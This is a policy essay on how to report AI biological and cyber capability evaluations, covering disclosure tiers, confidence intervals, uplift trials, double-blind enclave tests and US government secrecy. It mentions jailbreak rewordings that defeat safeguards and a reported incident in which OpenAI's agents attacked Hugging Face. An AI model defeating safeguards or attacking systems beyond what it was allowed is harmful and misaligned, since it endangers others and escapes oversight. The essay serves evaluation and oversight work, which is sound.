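The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* gives the industry's advice on reporting tests of what models can do in biology. Anyone may read items in the public tier. Items in the middle tier go to trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and known researchers. Private items go only to people who have to act on them, usually the model's developer. The Forum would share an item more widely only if it were highly confident that doing so would create no information or attention hazard.

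*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria, refined with comments from 23 experts. A reader can use it to grade a system card, giving each criterion a full point, half a point or nothing. The grade measures only how well the developer reported its tests, so a clear account of a badly designed test could get full marks. The standard is meant for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and offers only preliminary guidance on trials with people.

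*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post for government testers by Canada's department for innovation, science and economic development (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as open as possible and choose deliberately what to hold back. This is the opposite of the Forum's default. The post is part of a series by members of an international network of government evaluators. According to UK AISI, ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, set up the network in November 2024.

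### Twelve items and their tiers

| Item | Forum's tier | Forum's reason | Where ISED or STREAM asks for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Public | It shows what the test covered without sensitive detail | ISED: the kind of user and setting the test represents |
| Model and settings | Model's name public, with exceptions | Others can interpret or repeat the test | STREAM: the exact version. ISED: settings and standing instructions |
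| Participants | Public | Their experience affects what the result means | STREAM: how evaluators recruited people for a human comparison |
| Method | Outline public, details for trusted networks | Readers need to judge the test, but details may be hazardous or proprietary | STREAM: number of questions and how graders worked. ISED: the scoring formula or code |
| Example task | Public if harmless or redacted | It makes the result concrete and builds trust | STREAM: a sample answer, and whether the example is typical |
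| Score with uncertainty | Main finding public, detailed analysis for trusted networks | The finding supports trust, but details may point to a hazard | ISED: a confidence interval. STREAM: the number of runs |
| Results before and after safeguards | Overall risk levels public | They are part of the main finding | STREAM: which safeguards were active |
| Limitations | Public | They prevent misreading | ISED: conflicts of interest. STREAM: disagreements over interpretation |
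| Threat model | Full version for trusted networks | Experts can discuss it without spreading a plan | STREAM: the type of attacker and misuse, in public |
| Elicitation method | Trusted networks | It helps others reproduce the result, but could help people misuse the model | STREAM: a proper public description |
| Vulnerabilities | Private | They show how to exploit a particular model | ISED: trusted government bodies may need them too |
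| Dataset | Private | It may contain hazardous or proprietary material | ISED: how evaluators built and checked it |

A threat model describes who might cause harm and how. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Readers need about that much detail to judge whether a test is relevant. The Forum objects to publishing the full threat model, which might include the route the group would take. An institute could give readers enough detail and still meet that objection by describing the attacker and leaving out the route.

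The disagreement over how much to report about elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model, for example by giving it extra tools or further training, is harder to settle. A tester who does this badly will make a dangerous model look harmless, so readers need to know how hard the tester tried. But a good description also teaches criminals how to get more from the model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many experts wanted the method published, but that the Forum could not reach a consensus. It suggests publishing the hours spent and the general approach, such as "the model could use software tools". That seems a fair compromise for the public version, although hours are a poor measure of the testers' skill.

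The Forum's advice on naming models is inconsistent. It recommends naming a model that is already publicly available so that outside security experts can work on the problem. Elsewhere, it advises against identifying a model with a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Both recommendations apply to a publicly available model with such a weakness that hasn't been fixed. An institute could wait to name a hosted model until the weakness is fixed, but a fix may never be available for a downloadable model.

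Scores need a confidence interval because a test samples only some of the questions that evaluators could have asked. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent. Another model that gets 87 may be no better, because the four-point difference has an interval of about −6 to 14 points if the two tests are treated as independent.

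Developers can test a model before adding safeguards, to see what it is able to do, and again afterwards, to see what an ordinary customer would get. The Forum wants them to report the risk level for both. McCaslin and colleagues warn that reporting only the later result makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if somebody found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards. A low score after safeguards can mean that the model lacks the capability or that it refused to answer, and only the earlier test can show which.

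When an item is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues would let the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print a statement from that body in the system card. Readers still can't check the item, but they no longer depend on the developer alone.

### One trial written up for three audiences

Suppose the institute runs a larger version of its original trial (all figures here are invented). It randomly assigns 160 people with no laboratory training to two groups of 80. Both groups can use the internet, and one can also use the new model with its safeguards switched off. In the group with the model, 32 people (40 per cent) finish the task, compared with 20 (25 per cent) in the other group.

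difference = 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15

standard error = √(0.40 × 0.60 / 80 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 80) ≈ 0.073

95% interval = 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.073 ≈ 0.01 to 0.29

The model probably helped, but the trial can't distinguish a trivial effect from a very large one. If the institute had set its threshold at 10 points, its best estimate would be above the threshold, but much of the interval would be below it. Someone who began with no view about the size of the effect would put the chance that it exceeds 10 points at about 75 per cent. Testing four times as many people would have narrowed the interval only to about 8 to 22 points. Announcing that the model "crossed the threshold" would therefore overstate the result, and reporting "no conclusive evidence of danger" would be just as misleading.

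The institute's testers then ask the version that customers will use 200 of the participants' questions, and it refuses to answer 180. When the testers reword the questions in a certain way, it refuses only 30.

The public report could read:

> The institute tested whether this model, version 2.1, helps people with no laboratory training to complete a task that a maker of biological weapons would also have to master. The task used a harmless organism. The institute assigned 160 adults at random to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the model, whose safeguards were switched off. Of the 80 people with the model, 32 finished (40 per cent), compared with 20 of the 80 without it (25 per cent). The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1 to 29. Before the trial, the institute set 10 points as the level that would call for stronger safeguards.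 The true effect is probably above that level, but the trial was too small to be sure. It covered one stage of a longer process and did not test whether people could obtain materials. The developer provided the model and paid none of the costs. Sixty days after every first report, the institute publishes results with safeguards switched on.

Vetted experts would get an annex under a confidentiality agreement:

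> The task had nine steps. Of the 60 people who failed without the model, 31 stopped at step four, compared with 14 of the 48 who failed with it. The annex identifies the step, explains why it matters to an attacker, and gives the full threat model. Participants had four hours of training in using the model. Two engineers spent 40 hours preparing the model's instructions, which the annex describes. Approved readers may read the transcripts at the institute but not copy them.

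The developer alone would receive:

> The version for customers refused 180 of 200 questions about the task. It refused 30 after the questions were reworded. The attached file contains the rewording, the questions and the model's answers. The institute will repeat the test before the model goes on sale.

DNA suppliers and the relevant government agencies might also need the name of step four, which they could receive as vetted readers.

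The hardest result to report is that the safeguards stopped 180 of the 200 questions. The institute could truthfully publish that figure, but it would give false comfort because the institute knows a rewording that defeats most of them. If it mentioned the weakness, it would tell attackers that one exists. Holding back the safeguard results for 60 days avoids both problems, provided that the institute does the same for models with no known weakness. The drawback is that people will use a new model for several weeks before they learn how well its safeguards worked. The Frontier Model Forum suggests releasing vulnerabilities more widely after a repair or a preset time, such as 12 months. Sixty days seems long enough for the rates alone, because they don't reveal the rewording.

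### When the amount disclosed depends on the result

The Forum says the tier for eight of its 18 categories of information, including the model's name, the example tasks and the main findings, may depend on the result. It also reports that "some experts" think a developer should be more open than usual when it claims that a model is safe to release because the model lacks a dangerous capability (an inability claim). The Forum says researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall risk level if the model has crossed a threshold.

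There is a good case for requiring developers to report more detail when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability than when they claim that it has one. A developer making an inability claim asks everyone else to accept the risk of a release on the strength of its tests. If the tests were poor, nobody may notice until the harm occurs, and the developer has a commercial reason not to examine them closely. A developer that reports a dangerous capability is arguing against its own interest, so readers need less evidence to believe it. The details behind an inability claim are also less hazardous to publish, since a transcript of a model giving useless advice will not help a terrorist much.

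But readers can draw conclusions from a report's length. Suppose a developer publishes ten pages on biology for each of three models, including example tasks and the branch of biology it tested, then publishes one page for the fourth. If that page doesn't state a risk level, readers will infer one, much as a missing report raised the chance of an alarming result to 71 per cent in the earlier example. If it does state the level, readers learn nothing more from its brevity about whether the model is dangerous, but the omissions can still show where the danger lies. If the developer named virology in the first three reports and doesn't name the branch it tested in the fourth, the omission draws attention to virology.

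This problem is worse for models near the threshold. A developer that is fairly sure its model is safe might publish eight pages, and one that is less sure might publish five. Readers could then use the page counts to rank the models by their developers' confidence, which nobody meant to disclose. Developers that add safeguards as a precaution avoid claiming that their model lacks the capability, but they still have to decide how much to publish.

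An institute can serve most of the rule's purpose if it decides what to redact based on the task rather than the result. Before testing the first model on a task, it would choose the public example, redact anything hazardous, and decide which fields every report will contain. It would then use the same form for every model. Every report would include the main finding, so readers would have nothing to guess from its length. McCaslin and colleagues also ask for a sample answer, which the institute could take from a harmless practice question, because a model's best answer to a real one might be too dangerous to print.

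An independent body would read the complete evidence for every evaluation, whatever the result, and publish a signed statement in the same place in each report. This would give claims that a model lacks a capability the extra scrutiny that the Forum's experts wanted, without making those reports visibly longer. The developer would also receive a private annex after every evaluation, even if it stated only that testers found no weakness, so that the existence of an annex would not reveal whether they had found one.

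A uniform rule that keeps transcripts private leaves less public evidence for claims that a model lacks a capability. A developer with a harmless model would have to withhold transcripts it could safely publish, and outside researchers couldn't check them for mistakes that the independent body missed. For biology, I think this loss is justified when a task comes close to real weapons work. When a task is harmless no matter how well the model performs it, the better uniform rule is to publish almost everything.

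### The laboratory trial of February 2026

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did roughly that. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group with only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

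The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With AI, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent without it, a difference slightly too small to be statistically significant. The group with AI also got further through most of the steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

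This result does not prove that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but the tasks were far harder than expected. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the simple formula used above, the difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a rough interval of −9 to 6. A gain of 6 points would nearly double the 6.6 per cent success rate without AI, and the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. When success is rare, a report should give both the difference and the ratio, because the same result can look small by one measure and large by the other.

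Hong and colleagues published many details of their trial, including the criteria for success in each task, the models available, the cells and harmless virus they used, and their analysis code. They had registered the trial before it began and the analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. They also state that the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. The result therefore reflects the models' ability more than what customers would have received.

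This goes well beyond the Forum's own tiers, which would restrict the detailed methods of uplift trials to trusted networks or keep them private. Yet the Forum helped to pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, which assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. The trial's design probably explains why. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers chose tasks that used harmless materials and did not fit together into one real project, so a reader can't follow them from start to finish and end up with a dangerous virus.

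The list of available items does not include the participants' conversations with the models. Participants could switch between models, so the trial gives no separate score for each company's product. That protects any company whose model was unusually helpful, but customers and regulators cannot compare the models. Readers might also want to know whether the board would have authorised publication if half of the AI group had succeeded.

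The result began to go out of date before the trial ended. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session, and it cites system cards for two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Hong and colleagues caution against using their figures to estimate the worst that leading models could do. The date in their title, "Mid-2025", is one of the most useful disclosures in the paper because anyone who quotes the title also shows how old the evidence is.

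### UK AISI on Claude Mythos Preview

Governments can publish much faster when a test has no human participants. Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* the same month.

The institute used two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" challenges, a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level challenges. No model had completed one before April 2025. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute calls "The Last Ones" and estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

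UK AISI reported the number of attempts and the limit on how much text the model could process in each, 100 million tokens (fragments of words). It also compared the model with older ones. It explained that the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. It recommended that organisations take precautions such as installing security updates promptly.

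The report contains no transcripts or working attacks. It also leaves out which safeguards were active during the tests and the exact version of the model, both of which STREAM would require. It gives no confidence interval for the three successes in ten, although a reader can calculate one of roughly 11 to 60 per cent.

The circumstances here favoured openness. The Forum's reasoning about thresholds might have justified publishing only a risk level for such an alarming result, but its tiers are for biology. Organisations could act on this warning by repairing their systems, and Anthropic was withholding the model from general release, so most criminals who read about it could not use it. The report also gave the public evidence to weigh against the developer's own account, which people could not have debated properly if every test had been secret. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence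 on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* describes how sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and how some pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on a range of tests.

The report was out of date in about a month. UK AISI's follow-up, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the simulation "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It had also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten, although the institute had reported in April that Mythos Preview could not complete it. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, dates the follow-up to a Wednesday in mid-May, which would be 13 May.

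The increase from three successes to six in ten attempts could be luck. The result on Cooling Tower is harder to attribute to luck, and it shows why the version number matters. Both reports were about "Mythos Preview", and someone who read only the first would have been wrong about what the second version could do. Meanwhile, GPT-5.5 had matched the April result on The Last Ones.

The April report's finding that the first version could take over a small, weakly defended network is still true, but its claim about what the model could *not* do no longer holds. A new version, a larger budget or a better elicitation method can overturn an inability claim, so a report should state which version the claim covers and what would require a new test. STREAM already asks developers to predict near-term performance and to say what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong.

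A report should also say when a test has become too easy to show how much better a new model is than the previous one. A model that scores 100 per cent might be slightly better or vastly better. By May, the newest models were succeeding almost every time on the longest tasks in UK AISI's set of shorter challenges, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. When the models had no token limit, UK AISI could no longer calculate how long a task they could handle.

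### Making private tests checkable

Keeping test questions secret protects the public from dangerous information and helps keep the test valid. If a model was trained on the questions, its score no longer shows how it would do on new ones. But outsiders can't examine secret questions, so evaluators have looked for ways to prove claims about a test without publishing it.

The simplest approach is to publish some questions and keep the rest private. ISED recommends comparing a model's scores on the two sets. If a model gets 90 per cent on the published questions and 60 per cent on equally difficult private ones, it has probably trained on the published set. Evaluators would have to keep a large proportion of the questions private, because a developer can generate thousands of imitations from the published ones. The comparison doesn't detect scores that are too low because the developer tested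 the model carelessly or the model refused to answer, which is the usual worry for dangerous capabilities.

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions with their answers in scrambled form. A hash function turns any text into a string of characters that nobody can feasibly turn back into the text. Experts write questions and hash their answers, then answer each other's questions and hash those answers too. An organiser keeps the questions on which the hashes agree, without seeing the answers, and publishes them with the hashes. Anyone testing a model hashes its answers and checks whether they match the published hashes.

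The method works only for short, exact answers, since a single different letter produces a completely different hash. It also fails if an attacker can guess the answer, for example by hashing "yes" and "no" and seeing which one matches. Bricman therefore suggests a deliberately slow function that takes about a minute for each guess on one core of an ordinary processor. If the answer must be one of 10,000 known chemicals, trying them all would take about a week on one core, but only ten minutes on a thousand. An AI model could shorten the search further by ranking the most likely answers first. The questions themselves remain readable, so a list of them could be an attention hazard even if nobody recovers an answer.

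*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August a Google DeepMind pilot that hides the evaluator's questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator. Previously, an outside evaluator either sent its questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could in principle read them, or asked for a copy of the model, which developers rarely give. The pilot used a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the company running it can't read the data.

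Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the procedure:

1. One side starts the enclave, which produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.
2. Both sides check the fingerprint against the software they agreed to use.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews the other's code, parts of which may be blacked out, and approves the test.
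5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

The blacked-out code could copy the questions and send them out, so the designers let it use only approved operations, none of which can send data.

In the pilot, a non-profit called AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattack and self-harm, using questions that no model had processed before, from a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test on harmful content in a Singaporean setting. The pilot was the first in which both sides had confidential material to protect. An attempt by Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024 had used only a public model and public questions, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote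 the software.

The guarantee was weaker than "double-blind" suggests. The model relied on some Google code that AVERI could not fully inspect and agreed to accept. Google's services also signed and verified the fingerprint. The general argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip maker are unlikely to conspire against a customer, but here Google was both the cloud company and the developer of the model being tested. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google, and they plan to reduce the trust needed. An evaluator could go further and insist on a cloud run by somebody else.

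The pilot showed that such a test can run, but no scores were published, so outsiders don't know how the model did. An enclave can prove that the developer did not see the questions, but not that the questions were good or that the evaluator will publish a bad result. For those assurances, readers still need the fixed form of report and an independent body that has read the questions.

Choosing who receives the results could help an institute with a disclosure rule. If only the institute learned the score, the developer could not reveal it by delaying a launch or boasting. But the developer also could not fix a weakness it did not know about, so the institute would still have to send it the private annex. Laboratory trials like that of Hong and colleagues would be harder to run in an enclave, because the evidence comes from people working at a bench.

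## Who should decide, and who can check the decision

So far, the institute has decided alone what to publish about its trial. The developer, an outside evaluator, a security agency or an independent board could decide instead. Each knows something the others don't, and each has its own reasons to prefer withholding or publishing.

A developer knows its model best, including how its own staff use it, but an alarming result can cost it sales. An outside evaluator has less at stake financially, but it also has less access to the model and to information about its use. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators can often only question a model and read its answers, and that they get days rather than weeks to do so. UK AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with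 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back also has a reason to soften its findings.

A civilian agency such as CAISI can compare models from several companies, but it needs the developers' cooperation and its political superiors' support. A security agency such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks, knows more about what foreign hackers can do, but it may want to keep a software flaw secret so that it can use the flaw itself. An independent board has no commercial or intelligence interests to protect, but it depends on others for information. Its members may expect more blame if an attack follows publication than if they withhold a warning.

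| Decider | What it knows best | What it gains from silence | What it gains from publicity | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its model, safeguards and internal use | Sales, trade secrets and fewer lawsuits | Customers' trust, or a name for powerful models | Regulators and courts, where a law applies |
| Outside evaluator | The tests it ran | Future invitations | Reputation and funding | The developer, if the contract allows it |
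| Civilian agency | How different companies' models compare | Peace with ministers and developers | Influence, and credit for its minister | Ministers or the White House |
| Security agency | Foreign hackers' abilities and unrepaired flaws | Flaws it can use, and less scrutiny | Perhaps some deterrence | The head of government, or a legislature that can see its records |
| Independent board | Whatever the others show it | No blame for helping an attacker | A reputation for independence | Whoever appoints it, unless a law protects it |

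The power to overrule matters because several of these bodies may hold the same result. Suppose, with invented figures, that five of them hold a dangerous result, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If any one of them can publish alone, the chance that the result comes out is about 41 per cent:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

When any one of several bodies can publish a result alone, a single misjudgement can release something harmful. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Giving every body a veto creates the opposite problem. If each of five bodies has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless result, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will block it. If each is equally likely to wrongly approve a harmful result, a majority vote would reduce the chance of either mistake to about 0.9 per cent. It would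 be less reliable in practice, because all five would probably read the same test report and could share its errors.

The United States has no such vote. During 2026 responsibility for the decision shifted from a civilian agency towards the White House and the security agencies, and outsiders still can't see the rules.

### CAISI's published assessments

The Trump administration at first wanted CAISI to publish its findings. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the centre to study Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate".

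That autumn CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a press release from CAISI's parent institute, NIST, reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives. A company could use these figures to choose a model. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, could also use them to support his claim in the same release that "American AI dominates".

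CAISI later assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, which another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released in November 2025. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

These reports suited the department that published them, so they are weak evidence that it would also have published bad news about American companies. CAISI had explicit instructions to publish on Chinese models. Earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave its parent institute access to the companies' new models but did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

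The institute had also withheld findings before. In October 2024, about 40 researchers at an exercise it ran found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, but it never published the report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the institute wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former employee said publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too.

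### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave security officials the leading role in testing AI models for cyberattack capabilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), required the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to do two things within 60 days.

The agencies first had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' cyberattack abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. The agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

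They also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. The order says that this section does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The order is narrower than some accounts suggest. It covers benchmarking for cyberattack and does not mention biological weapons in that context. It classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. It does not name CAISI or direct it to stop publishing, and it lists the Commerce Department only among those the lead agencies must consult.

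Ten days later, the government showed how much power it has outside any voluntary framework. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit discussed below, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive on 12 June that led the company to suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide within 90 minutes. The department relied on an export-control power that it had never before used to control access to an AI model, and it lifted the controls on 30 June. Developers may reasonably question how voluntary the rest of the process is.

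### The reported halt at CAISI

The week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The story, which the Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed sources. They said one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House. They also said CAISI was still testing models internally, and that the White House had made CAISI take down a May announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction in her quoted statement.

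On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd, a Republican who supports the order's security aims, argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. His letter refers to "reports" of the halt, so it does not independently confirm them.

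Budd also wrote that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order's wording doesn't clearly support this. It mentions sharing as part of a task given to all the lead agencies together, and it gives the director the "determination", which most naturally means deciding whether a model is covered. On Budd's reading, the NSA could stop the other agencies from sharing any assessments.

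The halt was not complete. On 23 July CAISI and UK AISI released a joint assessment of a new Moonshot model, Kimi K3, and updated it on 12 August. In UK AISI's simulated attack, "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. CAISI (2026) published the assessment a few days before Moonshot was due to make the model downloadable, which gave defenders a little time to prepare.

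But the assessment covered only cyberattack. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, and why officials had blocked its reports. The assessment gives a possible innocent explanation for its narrow scope, since it was preliminary and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the testers could run. If officials did remove the censorship findings, the security argument for classified testing can't explain it, because knowing that a model repeats propaganda does not help anyone break into a computer.

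CAISI also lacked stable leadership. In April the White House forced out a new director after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the parent institute took over temporarily.

### The unpublished framework and the lawsuit

On 3 August a White House official, whom Axios did not name, said the framework was finished but declined to describe it. The official said that its being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Three unnamed sources then told Axios that only participating companies would see the details, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Other companies had to guess at the details, and so did American allies, who did not know whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner.

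Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants, and the criteria for early access, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to make the agencies process the request quickly. That month, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right signed a letter asking the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported.

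The two sides reached an agreement in September, but it did not lead to the release of the documents. Cairncross's office replied on 30 October that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure, according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an account of the government's letter and index by the news site Bot Mutiny. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal.

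| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and privileged internal communications |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged internal communications |
| 28 emails and letters to AI developers naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

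The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, so claiming it is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the framework after that remark. American rules have allowed this, under extra conditions, even after someone requests a document. The privilege for internal deliberation protects advice given before a decision, so it fits the May draft better than a finished framework that companies have already seen. But the government claims a separate privilege for presidential communications. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these claims by 6 November.

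The index shows that the framework is seven pages long and that officials began clearing trusted partners at least five weeks before finishing it. A reply that neither confirmed nor denied that the records existed would have revealed neither fact. The government says it is withholding the partners' names because it derived them from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers nominated their own customers.

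Meanwhile, CAISI's independence had become less certain. In September, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report, sourced to unnamed officials, that three senior CAISSI staff would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

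*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, says that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent head. Two unnamed former officials told the AP that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since an agency that gains influence at the White House usually finds it harder to publish something the White House dislikes.

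### The case for classified testing

The security argument for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. A good test of cyberattack ability may include unrepaired flaws in real software. If the NSA published its tasks, foreign hackers would learn which flaws it knows about and could infer which ones it probably doesn't. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the order but accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

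The threshold is sensitive too. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train or present a model to score just below it, and a foreign government would learn from it which abilities most worry the United States. If scores were published before a model was fixed, criminals would know which model to try. Developers may also show more, including versions of a model without safeguards, to officials who can promise secrecy. The NSA can compare a model's methods with those of foreign hackers, whereas a civilian agency without access to intelligence might miss any resemblance.

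If the NSA never publishes a result, nobody can infer anything from its silence about a particular model. CAISI could not easily have made its silence so uninformative, because it had already been publishing for a year. The government can still help defenders without publishing results. A rural hospital needs software repairs much more than test scores, and the order sets up a clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute repairs. It also tells officials to give hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to defensive tools.

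These are good reasons to keep the tasks, the exact threshold and unrepaired flaws secret, probably under a security agency's control. They give much less support to hiding how companies submit models and how officials choose partners.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the tests are sound. Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Classified tests can be as flawed as any others, and fewer people can notice the flaws. Congress could reduce this problem without publishing the tasks by letting auditors with security clearances repeat a sample of the tests and report how often their results match the originals.

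Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. A trusted partner gets a powerful model before its competitors do, which may be worth a lot of money. Protect Democracy argues that rejected companies can't know why the government turned them down, and that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen. Protect Democracy has no proof of favouritism, but the government has published nothing that would disprove it. The Cato Institute raised the same concern in August. Publishing the selection criteria and the number of applicants would help, and would not require the government to name any customers.

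Allies and defenders lose information as well. Hickok thinks that few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify models for their use, and that many security staff at companies running American infrastructure will not learn how models score. The clearinghouse can tell them about a flaw somebody has found, but it may not tell them that a new model is much better at finding flaws, which would be a reason to spend more on security before somebody finds the next one.

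Protect Democracy contrasts this with what happened after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published detailed reports on what went wrong. Other developers could compare their controls with OpenAI's, but they can't tell whether the government's framework tests for the same failure. The comparison is limited because the attack was already public and OpenAI had strong reasons to explain itself.

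### What UK AISI still publishes

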